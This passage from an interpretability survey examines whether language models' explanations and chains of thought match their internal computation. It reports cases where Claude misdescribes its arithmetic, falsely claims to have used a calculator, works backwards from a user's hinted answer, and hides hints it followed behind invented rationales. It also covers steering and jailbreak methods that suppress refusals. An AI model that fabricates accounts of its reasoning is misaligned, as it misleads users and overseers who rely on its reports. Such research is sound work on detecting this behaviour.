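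Combining the two paths gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The next closest, 85, is seven away. The model gets the correct tens digit without a separate carrying step because the estimate uses both full numbers, so it already includes the extra ten.

The researchers tested this structure by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup feature active in an academic citation, where the model had to add a journal's volume number to its founding date to predict the year 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998, so the feature affects the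 last digit.

These interventions are good evidence for separate paths but a weaker test of whether the model carries. The answer 98 is what the model would give if it added 9 and 9, which also produces a carry, so a model using column addition would keep the same tens digit. A better test would replace the features for 6 and 9 with features for 1 and 4, which also add up to a number ending in 5 but produce no carry. A model that carries should then answer 85, while a model with a separate size estimate should still answer 95.

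The original graph was for the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", and the model might have used a different method in conversation. Lindsey and colleagues therefore recomputed the graph from the token "95" in the conversation that contained the explanation. They found the same input, addition, lookup and sum features, so a change of method can't explain the mismatch.

Even the second graph explains only "95". To find out why the model later wrote "carried", researchers would have to trace that word. The case shows that the model's description of its method is wrong, but not what produced that description. It contains no evidence that the model had an accurate description and withheld it.

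### Is the explanation incomplete or false?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the model omitted its use of lookup features, and classes such explanations as "lossy, not false". That fits the first claim in the table reasonably well. The model did combine 6 and 9, although the feature it used promotes answers ending in 5 and does not represent the full 15.

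The description does not fit the rest of the explanation. Carrying the one and adding 3, 5 and 1 are specific steps that are supposed to produce the tens digit, but in the graph the tens digit comes from the size estimate. Barez and colleagues also note that written reasoning of this kind can still affect the conclusion, but here the model wrote 95 before it explained anything.

A better defence of the omission reading is that the model also carried the one in a part of its computation not shown in the graph. Studies of other models show what evidence this would require. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict one property from a model's internal activity, on the open model Olmo-3-7B. The probes could recover the carry at every layer. Dalton then swapped activity between pairs of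 problems that differed in one carry, so that a successful swap would change only one digit of the answer. With a method that learns which part of the activity to swap, this worked for 12.5% of 64 pairs in the fully trained model and 1.6% in an earlier version. Replacing the activity directly never worked.

The carry information was evidently present, but Dalton could not show that the model used it. A probe can also pick up something other than a carry. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes an apparent carry signal in a Llama model that was probably the tens digit of the answer, since the carry and the tens digit always changed together in the test problems. On random problems, where the two varied independently, the signal did not match the carry at all.

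*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) examines 44 small models trained only on arithmetic and finds that the addition models do use a carry, which affects the correct digit. Defending Claude's account would require similar evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For now, the second and third claims conflict with the best available account of how the model produced the tens digit, though the model could also be using a carry alongside the estimate.

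### A report of the method or a justification of the answer?

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a model learning to do a task in one way and to explain it in another. The model could imitate people's written explanations of column addition, but nobody gave it a method for adding in a single forward pass. If this is right, the model would say it carried digits no matter which method it used. The account is plausible but untested, and Anthropic's summary says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference in learning.

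People can also misdescribe their own thinking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on an argument by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, and adds that people may be able to report information involved in their thinking without access to the process that used it. Similarly, Claude's explanation correctly names the digits 6 and 9, which the model used, but then describes a process that the graph does not support.

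One could object that the explanation was never meant to describe the model's internal process. A pupil who remembers that 36 and 59 make 95 might still show the column addition when asked how they got it, because the teacher wants to see that the answer is right. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes this view of language models in general, holding that a model asked why it gave an answer produces a justification based on the subject matter, not a trace of its activations. By that standard, Claude's reply is a good answer.

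The model's reply is in the first person and the past tense, and it answers the question "how did you get that?", so a reader would reasonably take it as a description of what happened and might use it to predict the model's mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, but when the researchers suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five. An incorrect account of the method can therefore mislead a user even when every step in it is valid arithmetic.

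To distinguish a report from a justification, researchers must find out what the explanation depends on. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires a self-report to be accurate and "grounded", meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes were different. The influence must also be internal, so a report does not qualify if the model worked out its state by rereading its own output. Claude's explanation of the sum is inaccurate, and Claude could have constructed it using only the problem and the answer in the conversation.

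Researchers could test the explanation directly by changing how the model computes the sum, keeping "95" in the conversation and asking the same question. If the explanation stays the same under every change, it is probably a justification. Researchers could also ask explicitly about the internal method and offer several descriptions, only one of them correct. A model that had only taken the original question as a request for a justification might then choose the right description. If it still chose carrying, misunderstanding the question would no longer explain the error. Both tests would need repeated samples, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against drawing firm conclusions about faithfulness from a single output.

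Models can sometimes pass a test of grounding. When Lindsey inserted the internal representation of a concept into Claude Opus 4.1, the model noticed and named it about 20% of the time at the best layer and insertion strength. But recognising an inserted concept is much simpler than describing the steps of a calculation.

Eftekharizadeh tried to show that models' explanations of their multiple-choice answers are grounded. A sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it, yet when asked why, they seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the internal representation of the expert's suggestion influenced the explanation anyway. In the model with the largest effect, altering that representation changed the explanation's predicted wording. However, a control fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to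 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the expert had suggested.

### Four verdicts and the evidence they need

An explanation can contain several claims, so each needs its own verdict.

- *Matches*: the graph contains the stated step, and altering that step in the original model changes the answer as the claim predicts. A feature whose label shares a word with the explanation is not enough. In the addition case, the claim that the model combined 6 and 9 comes closest.
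- *Omits*: an intervention shows that a factor missing from the explanation influenced the answer. Since no explanation can include everything, the researcher also has to say why this factor matters to the reader. Claude's failure to mention the size estimate is an omission.
- *Contradicts*: the explanation credits one step with a result that another mechanism produced. Ideally, an intervention also gives a result that the stated step rules out. The claims about carrying and adding the tens belong here, although the swap to 1 and 4 would make the case stronger.
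- *Cannot tell*: the claim is too vague to test, the relevant part of the graph is missing or unreadable, or an intervention does no better than its control. When *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* applied automatic labelling to about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 feature groups received a name that described an arithmetic mechanism. Graphs labelled that coarsely can neither support nor contradict a claim about carrying. A failed control likewise means, in Eftekharizadeh's terms, that the claim is "not established", and the model may still have used the step in a way the experiment could not detect.

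## Reasoning backwards from a hinted answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its mistaken account of adding 36 and 59 after it had already answered 95, so the account could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the answer may depend on a false step, and a user who checks that step is checking something the model did not do. To study this, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model three related maths problems and compared each chain of thought with its attribution graph.

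### Three problems, two of them beyond the model

| Value the model needs | Answer suggested by the user? | What the model writes | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | Yes | It takes the square root | It computes the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | No | It used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| cos(23423) | Yes, 4 | The cosine is 0.8 | It derives 0.8 from the suggested 4 |

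In the square-root problem, the chain of thought is faithful. The graph shows that the model computes the square root of 64 as 8 and uses that to get 0.8 for the square root of 0.64.

The model cannot compute cos(23423) directly. When nobody suggests an answer, it claims to have used a calculator. This claim is false regardless of what is in the graph, because the model had no calculator. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was probably guessing, and they call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth.

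The evidence that it guessed is weaker than the evidence that it had no calculator, because it rests on what the graph lacks. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model might still have favoured certain digits, since the cosine of a random angle tends to be close to 1 or −1. That tendency is strong. The probability that such a cosine is beyond 0.9 in either direction is

$$\frac{2\arccos(0.9)}{\pi} \approx 0.29,$$

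compared with 0.10 if every value from −1 to 1 were equally likely. A model that had picked up this pattern would be making an informed guess, and the graph might not show it.

In the remaining problem, the user says they worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model has to find a cosine and multiply it by 5. It writes 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 4. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model chooses its steps to reach the answer the user suggested.

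A reader can't detect this from the text alone. The faithful chain of thought also relies on 0.8, which is correct there. Even checking with a calculator might not reveal the problem, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which happens to round to 0.8.

### From the suggested 4 to the written 0.8

Done properly, the calculation starts with the cosine, $x = \cos(23423)$, and then multiplies it to get $5x$. If the model already has a target answer $h$, it can skip the cosine and solve for the value that will produce the target:

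$$x = \frac{h}{5} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

The attribution graph shows the model doing this in four steps:

1. The user's suggested answer activates features for "4".
2. The 5 in the problem activates features for "5", and so does the phrase "Multiplying this by 5" in the model's own response.
3. These two groups activate features for dividing by 5, including one group labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8".
4. That group activates "say 8" features, and the model writes the 8 in 0.8.

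The model had therefore already written that it would multiply by 5 when it chose the 8. It then presented 0.8 as the cosine and 4 as the result. This looks to the user like independent confirmation of their answer, but it is the same answer divided by 5 and then multiplied by 5.

By the standards set out for the addition case, the chain of thought is incomplete and contains a false claim. It omits the user's suggestion, and it presents a number the model got by division as the result of a cosine calculation.

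#### Suppressing the features

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model, the features later in the chain became less active. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made the model less likely to begin its number with an 8, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

The result for "say 8" means little, because a feature gets that label by promoting an 8. The results for "4" and "divide by 5" are more informative, because a model doing the calculation it described should not have needed either group. The cosine of 23,423 doesn't depend on the user's answer, and finding it doesn't require dividing by 5. As with the Dallas prompt, though, replacing the target and predicting the new answer is a better test than suppression.

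#### Changing the hint

Changing the user's suggestion tests whether the model works backwards from it or computes the cosine, and requires no access to the model's internals. If the model works backwards, a suggestion of 3 should lead it to a cosine of 0.6 and a final answer of 3. If it computes the cosine, the suggestion should make no difference to its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggested answer in both the cosine and square-root problems. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at the answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the model always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself.

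The square-root problem is a useful control because it also contains a suggested answer, yet the model does not reason backwards from it. A suggestion alone is therefore not enough to cause backward reasoning. The two cases probably differ because the model can work out the square root but not the cosine, though two problems are too few to establish this.

Changing the hint shows that the final answer depends on it, but a model could also produce that pattern by writing an arbitrary cosine and then getting the multiplication wrong. The graph shows that the hint already influences the model's choice of cosine.

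#### What the case leaves open

The graph does not show why the model used the hint, because it takes attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features related to sycophancy, or to using hints, may be involved. Without that part of the mechanism, the reasoning can be called "motivated" only in the sense that the model worked backwards from the hinted answer. The graph does not show that the model was trying to please the user.

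Lindsey and colleagues also describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about the result before they looked. They knew which features to look for because they knew that the suggested answer was 4 and that the next step was to multiply by 5. Someone auditing a model for an unknown influence would not have this advantage. The researchers suggest looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts and could support an automatic detector, but they found none in this study.

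### How often models follow a hint without mentioning it

Researchers can run behavioural hint tests on thousands of questions, so these tests can show how common the problem is, which a single traced case can't. Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 covered several kinds of hint, some more worrying than a professor's opinion. One was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, along with the answer found there. For this type of hint, Claude's chain of thought was faithful 41% of the time, well above its average for all hints, while R1's was faithful 19% of the time, about half its average.

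Anthropic then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer indicated by a hint. The models learned to choose it in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up a rationale for the wrong answer. In one medical example, the model wrote a long argument for the hinted option without mentioning the hint. This resembles the cosine case, but nobody traced the computation, so it is unknown whether the model reasoned backwards from the answer.

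The models may have left the hints out of their reasoning because the questions were too easy. A model that can answer without a chain of thought has little need to write down the considerations that matter. Anthropic tested this explanation by training Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, which should have made it rely more on its written reasoning. Faithfulness rose at first, by a relative 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another, but levelled off at scores of 28% and 20%. It was also lower on average for harder questions, which fits the contrast between the cosine and square root examples.

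Newer Claude models follow incorrect hints less often than these models did, but they still follow some. The lower rate leaves fewer cases to score, and it gives little evidence about how openly a model reports the hints it does follow.

### When the hint takes effect

In the cosine problem, the hint determined an intermediate step before the model wrote it. Several studies of open models examine whether hints generally take effect that early.

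In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They took multiple-choice questions from four datasets and paired each question with a hint for every possible answer. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "resistant" if it kept its original answer, and "aligned" if the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Then they removed the responses that mentioned the hint.

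Their probes could partly predict a motivated response before the model wrote any reasoning. They had an AUC between 65% and 82%, where AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random non-motivated one, and 50% is chance. When the task was only to separate motivated from aligned responses, they did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the chain of thought did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama.

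These scores are consistent with a model that picks the hinted answer first and then writes a justification. But a model that is uncertain about a question is more likely to follow any hint, and the probes may be detecting that uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not determine which features their probes rely on or whether those features cause the behaviour. Their label is also broader than Lindsey and colleagues' term because it covers every switch to the hinted answer, whether or not the model worked backwards.

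A separate probe was used to predict the hinted option from the model's activity as the reasoning progressed. For Qwen-3-8B with an expert's suggestion, the probe's accuracy at one middle layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin interpret this as the model returning to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the model could also have used the hint throughout, because attention can retrieve it from the prompt at any point even if it isn't stored at every position. In Qwen and Gemma, the hint was easy to recover at the end even when the model had rejected it, so finding it there does not show that the model used it.

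In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combine probes with interventions and conclude that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before writing out their reasoning.

How often this happens seems to depend on the model's training. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for an answer before and after their chain of thought. Distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

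An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was idle, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in its final answer $A$ after each written step:

$$c_i = P(A \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \ldots, r_i),$$

where $r_1$ to $r_i$ are the steps so far. If the model had settled on $A$ from the start, $c_i$ should be high and flat. This was the usual pattern for instruction-tuned models on easier tasks.

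When a hint had changed the answer, two small distilled models showed rising confidence in the hinted answer during the chain of thought, even though the text never acknowledged the hint. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence was high from the start and stayed there, even when the text did acknowledge the hint. A chain of thought can therefore help produce an answer without acknowledging the hint behind it, and one that does acknowledge the hint may contribute almost nothing to the answer.

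### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests measure whether a model reports a particular influence, which is narrower than whether its reasoning is faithful.

Their main experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the original question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the chains of thought the model writes for each. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

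$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,].$$

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the original chain of thought. To measure the indirect effect, they leave out the hint but insert the chain of thought the model wrote when it had the hint. If that chain of thought only justified an answer the model had reached by other means, inserting it should not change the model's answer.

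With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains of thought did not mention the hint. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two datasets, but smaller for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect generally dominated when metadata stated the answer, while more of the influence passed through the written reasoning when black squares marked it.

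The larger models complicate this. Llama-3.3-70B showed positive indirect effects, but the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect for Qwen-3-32B on both datasets. Qwen's written reasoning made the hinted answer less likely, so the hint must have led the model to that answer some other way.

Zaman and Srivastava also trained a model to forget one written reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed when it responded without a chain of thought. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable chains that had failed the hint test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

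The researchers used a language model to label whether each chain of thought mentioned the hint. Its labels matched theirs 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the chains it flagged did mention it. Agreement could still be high because few chains mentioned the hint. The true share of chains that omit the hint could therefore differ from the high rates the researchers reported. They repeated the forgetting test and the test that replaces the chain with an ellipsis, using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

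These experiments are good evidence that reasoning which omits a hint can still affect the model's answer, but they don't show that the reasoning is accurate. Suppose researchers inserted the chain of thought from the cosine case under the same problem, without the suggested answer. The model would multiply the stated cosine, 0.8, by 5 and probably answer 4. The indirect effect would be large, yet the claim that the model had calculated the cosine would still be false. Zaman and Srivastava accept that some chains of thought are unfaithful, but argue that omitting a hint doesn't prove it. Showing that the reasoning in the cosine case was unfaithful required evidence beyond the missing hint.

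Anthropic's position is also reasonable if the purpose is monitoring. Someone reading a chain of thought to find out whether a model used stolen information needs the text to include that fact. Whether an omission counts as unfaithfulness or incompleteness matters little to that reader.

### Nudging instead of working backwards

*Thought Branches* proposes that a hint makes a model slightly more likely to make choices that favour the hinted answer throughout its chain of thought. These choices include which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to check an earlier step, and the small effects accumulate. In this account, the model neither copies the answer nor calculates back from it.

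In an invented example, a model weighs 15 considerations independently and picks whichever of two answers, A or B, most of them favour. If each consideration is equally likely to favour either answer, the model picks B half the time. If a hint raises each consideration's chance of favouring B to 60%, the model picks B 79% of the time. No sentence in its reasoning would look out of place, and the model would not have invented any step to reach B.

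To test the account, the researchers took chains of thought in which a 14-billion-parameter distilled model reached a wrong hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each chain off after a given sentence, placed the fragment under the same question without the hint, and had the model continue it many times. The model generally reached the hinted answer more often when they kept more of the chain, so the hint's influence had built up gradually in the text and remained after the hint was removed.

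A model that leaves out the hint may not be concealing anything. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, and mentioning a professor's opinion seldom helps with that.

The same test could distinguish nudging from backward reasoning. If researchers cut up the cosine chain this way, its influence should jump at the sentence that gives the cosine as 0.8, because the rest is simple multiplication. With nudging, the influence should increase gradually over many sentences. Nobody has run this comparison on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

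Some other evidence fits nudging less well. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models' confidence often rose sharply near the end of the reasoning, frequently at the last step. That step may just state the conclusion, so the finding does not rule out gradual pressure earlier. Anthropic describes a clearer exception in models it had trained to exploit hints, where the chain of thought abruptly switched from the correct answer to the hinted one without justification. Different hints and different training probably produce different mechanisms, so a result from one setting can't be assumed to hold in others.

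Nudging is reassuring for safety in one respect. An influence that never appears in the text has to act within the single run that produces each token, which limits how complicated a hidden plan can be. Some hidden reasoning is still possible within that limit, since in the cosine case the model divided by 5 without writing it down.

### What carries over to harmful requests

All of these experiments used arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. Even the hint about unauthorised access came with an ordinary test question, so the source of the answer was worrying but the request was harmless. None of the experiments shows that a model works backwards from a decision to refuse or comply, although it could conceivably do so when writing out its reasoning about a dangerous request.

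The design of the cosine study can still be used for harmful requests. Researchers could trace what produces the token that settles the conclusion in a chain of thought, change the factor they suspect is responsible, and check whether the reasoning changes with it. They would also need a control like the square-root problem, in which the same factor is present but should not determine the outcome. For refusals, this could be a harmless request that contains an alarming word.

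The graph for a refusal that cites danger would be much harder to read than the one for the cosine problem. There, "divide by 5" was a clear sign of backward reasoning because actually calculating the cosine doesn't involve that step. The refusal would have no equivalent sign, because features for danger would be active whether the model classified the request as dangerous and then refused, or settled on refusing first and then generated a reason.

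The missing account of attention also matters more for refusals than in the cosine case. There, the researchers could show that the model's explanation was false without explaining why it attended to the suggested 4. When a model refuses a request, a developer often wants to know why it reacted to one part of the request and not another, and the answer may depend on the attention patterns that the graph takes as given.

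## Tracing a plain refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or one for cleaning with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues used this request to study a refusal that depends on a simple inference. The two single-chemical requests are controls, like the square-root problem in the hinted cosine case. Since Claude answers both, neither chemical's name alone is enough to trigger the refusal.

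### Why the trace starts at "I"

Fine-tuning taught Claude to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues trace the first token, "I", as a proxy for the initial decision to refuse. An advertisement would normally open with some other word, so features that promote "I" here are promoting a refusal. Because the model has written nothing yet, everything in the graph comes from the prompt and its chat format. A graph for a later word would be harder to interpret, because once the model has written "I apologize, but", grammar alone favours continuing to refuse.

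Claude also begins other kinds of refusal with "I", so the word alone doesn't show why the model refused. When the researchers asked which sport a fictitious Michael Batkin plays, a harmless question, the model gave "I" a probability of 99.7%. To find the reason for a refusal, a researcher has to look at which features promote the "I".

### Bleach and ammonia

The path to the refusal has four main steps:

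1. Individual words such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia" activate their own features.
2. Together these activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals, which also cover related household products such as vinegar. This can't happen before the model reaches "ammonia", the last word of the request.
3. The danger features activate harmful-request features, which respond when a user asks for something dangerous or inappropriate.
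4. The harmful-request features activate a group for "the assistant should refuse", which activates a group that promotes "I" at the start of a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues note that the boundaries between these groups are fuzzy.

Two other groups of features matter. One responds to the chat format between a human and an assistant. The other represents an assistant warning a user, and both the assistant features and the refusal features suppress it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that safety training pushed the model so strongly towards its standard apology that the apology overrides a warning, which would otherwise be a suitable reply.

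To test the graph, they suppressed three groups of features in the original model and recorded its most likely response each time.

| Features suppressed | Response |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Complies with the request, but eventually adds a warning |
| Harmful request | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant context | Warns the user immediately |

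All three interventions prevented the standard refusal, but the responses differed in ways that fit the graph. When the researchers suppressed the danger features, the refusal and warning features weakened too, and the model wrote the advertisement. The late warning in that response also fits the graph, because the researchers did not suppress anything on the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's own text. When they suppressed the harmful-request features, the danger features could still influence the response, and the model wrote about safety.

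The third result shows that the refusal depends on the chat context as well as the danger. Without that context, nothing suppresses the warning features, so the model warns the user instead of apologising. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a related dependence in two open models. Strengthening a direction associated with a compliant persona reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 97% to 2%. Removing the assistant context is a different intervention and had a different outcome, since Claude still warned the user. In both experiments, though, researchers changed the model's response to a harmful request by altering its representation of its role, without editing the request.

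The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows that the combination in step 2 mattered but not how the model connected the two words.

### A direct question about a weapon

Lindsey and colleagues also traced Claude's refusal to explain how to make a bomb. They used it as a baseline for the acronym jailbreak, in which the model spells the harmful word before it refuses.

The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The dangerous-weapon features, together with features for the chat format and for requests, activate the harmful-request and refusal features, which make "I" more likely as the next token.

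The important step combines "bomb" and "make". A history question can mention a bomb, and a recipe can contain "make", so a model that refused on either word would refuse many harmless requests. The graph suggests that Claude's refusal depends on a more specific representation of what the user wants. The bleach case is stronger evidence because its controls show that Claude answers when either chemical appears alone. The equivalent control here would be to ask a harmless question about bombs and check that the topic features are active and the harmful-request features are not.

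### Harmful-request features across many prompts

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so the same features might play no part in other refusals. The cross-layer transcoder also provides what Lindsey and colleagues call global weights, which estimate how strongly any feature affects any other in general. They started from a harmful-request feature and used these weights to trace which features affect it and which features it affects.

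The features that feed into the harmful-request feature often represent particular concepts related to harm, such as assassination, blackmail and criminals. They are not specific to conversations with an assistant. The harmful-request feature then feeds into refusal features in deeper layers.

To check this, the researchers generated graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals, and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and the global weights between them were strong. This evidence is much broader than that from two traced prompts, but less direct, because the ranking comes from the graphs alone, without interventions.

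To explain this pattern, Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm from ordinary text during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects the features for these harms to general harmful-request features, which trigger a refusal. Two observations support this. The features for particular harms are active mostly in text resembling pretraining data, while the general ones are active mostly in conversations where a user asks for something harmful. Transcoders trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features.

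The second observation is ambiguous. A transcoder learns features for patterns that are common in its training text, and ordinary text contains few refusals by an assistant, so the transcoder could lack refusal features even if the model had them. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base models, which have had only pretraining, already show substantial refusal behaviour. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, take this result to suggest that fine-tuning amplifies existing circuitry. Both accounts could be partly right. Comparing the connections in one model before and after safety training would test this better than comparing transcoders trained on different text.

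### One refusal direction or many features?

Much of the other research on refusal looks for a direction in the model's activity instead of tracing individual features. Researchers subtract the model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones to get a refusal direction, which they can test by adding it to the model's activity or removing it. According to the summary of early work in *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

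Later studies have found that refusal has more structure than a single direction. If one direction controlled every refusal, the model could refuse a toxic mixture and a hateful joke for the same internal reason, whatever explanation it wrote. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested. Each direction in a cone controls refusal, and so does any combination of them with positive weights. Lindsey and colleagues consider their results consistent with a cone, because the influential features in Claude form several loose groups by meaning.

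Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three open models. The categories included hate speech and help with crimes, but also incomplete questions and requests that require a human body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

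Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the main difference was in how it worded the refusal. Joad and colleagues therefore describe the directions as a single control knob. The rates they report for Gemma can't establish this alone, because at that strength every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, which left little room for the directions to differ. They also report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, which is better evidence.

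Removing directions gave a different result. On pooled harmful prompts, removing the most effective single-category direction stopped only 14% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81%. Removing the mixed direction stopped 87% of refusals in Qwen and 70% in Llama. This suggests that the categories share a large component that no single category captures well. But removing the safety direction closest to Arditi and colleagues' direction stopped just 2% of Gemma's refusals in the pooled test, which is hard to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' statement that removing a safety direction makes refusals on safety prompts collapse.

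They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity at one layer into features but do not model how one layer affects the next. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to particular topics or styles. Some shared features were labeled as being about harm when the examples came from one dataset and about the model's limitations when they came from another. A feature named "harmful request" may therefore respond to something broader, which a researcher who looked only at dangerous prompts would miss.

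The autoencoder study recorded activity immediately before the response begins. By then, the model may already have combined its evidence of harm into a general signal to refuse. Studies of earlier stages find a separation between harm and refusal that is closer to the one in Claude's graphs. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) identifies separate harm and refusal features in two open chat models, and finds that the harm features affect the refusal features. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction from the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the harmfulness signal remained.

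*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* connects the two approaches by identifying the early features that most affect the refusal direction. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential was a feature for sexual content. This suggests that the model treated an innocent request as a sexual one, whereas the refusal direction alone would show only that the model was heading towards a refusal.

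#### Backup features

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) searched two open models for sets of features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance. It found evidence of redundant features that stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed.

Attribution graphs include only features that are active on the recorded prompt, so they would miss a dormant backup that could produce a refusal if the main path failed. If researchers suppress a group of danger features and the model still refuses, they could wrongly conclude that those features played no part in the original refusal, when a backup had taken over. The bleach result does not have this problem, because suppressing the danger features made Claude comply.

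### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Claude's refusal to name Michael Batkin's sport begins with the same word as its refusal to write the bleach advertisement, but the model computes it differently. "Can't answer" features are active by default in any conversation between a human and the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

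Lindsey and colleagues tested this by strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt. The model then named an apparently random sport, such as chess. The opposite test, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt, did not produce a refusal. The interventions also had to be very strong, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

In these examples, Claude refuses for lack of knowledge by default, unless it recognises something that switches the refusal off, whereas the bleach refusal occurs only when danger features switch it on. The two paths could still share later steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced the paths separately and did not test this, but Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it in open models in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*.

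Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. For example, all four prompts in a set might ask how to find a phone number. One names a fictional target, so the model should refuse for lack of knowledge. Another names a real but sensitive target, so the model should refuse for safety. The other two replace these targets with ones the model can properly answer about. They tested three models and a version of each that they had trained for both kinds of refusal.

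For each kind of refusal $r$, they averaged the difference in activity between the prompts the model refused and their matched controls:

$$d^{\,r} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\,h(x_i^{\,r,\text{refused}}) - h(x_i^{\,r,\text{answered}})\,\big].$$

At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Son and colleagues then split each direction into a part that both kinds of refusal share and a part specific to one kind. With the whole direction scaled to length 1, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39.

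These lengths sound like additional evidence that the shared part dominates, but they follow from the similarity. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, the part of each that lies along the line midway between them is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

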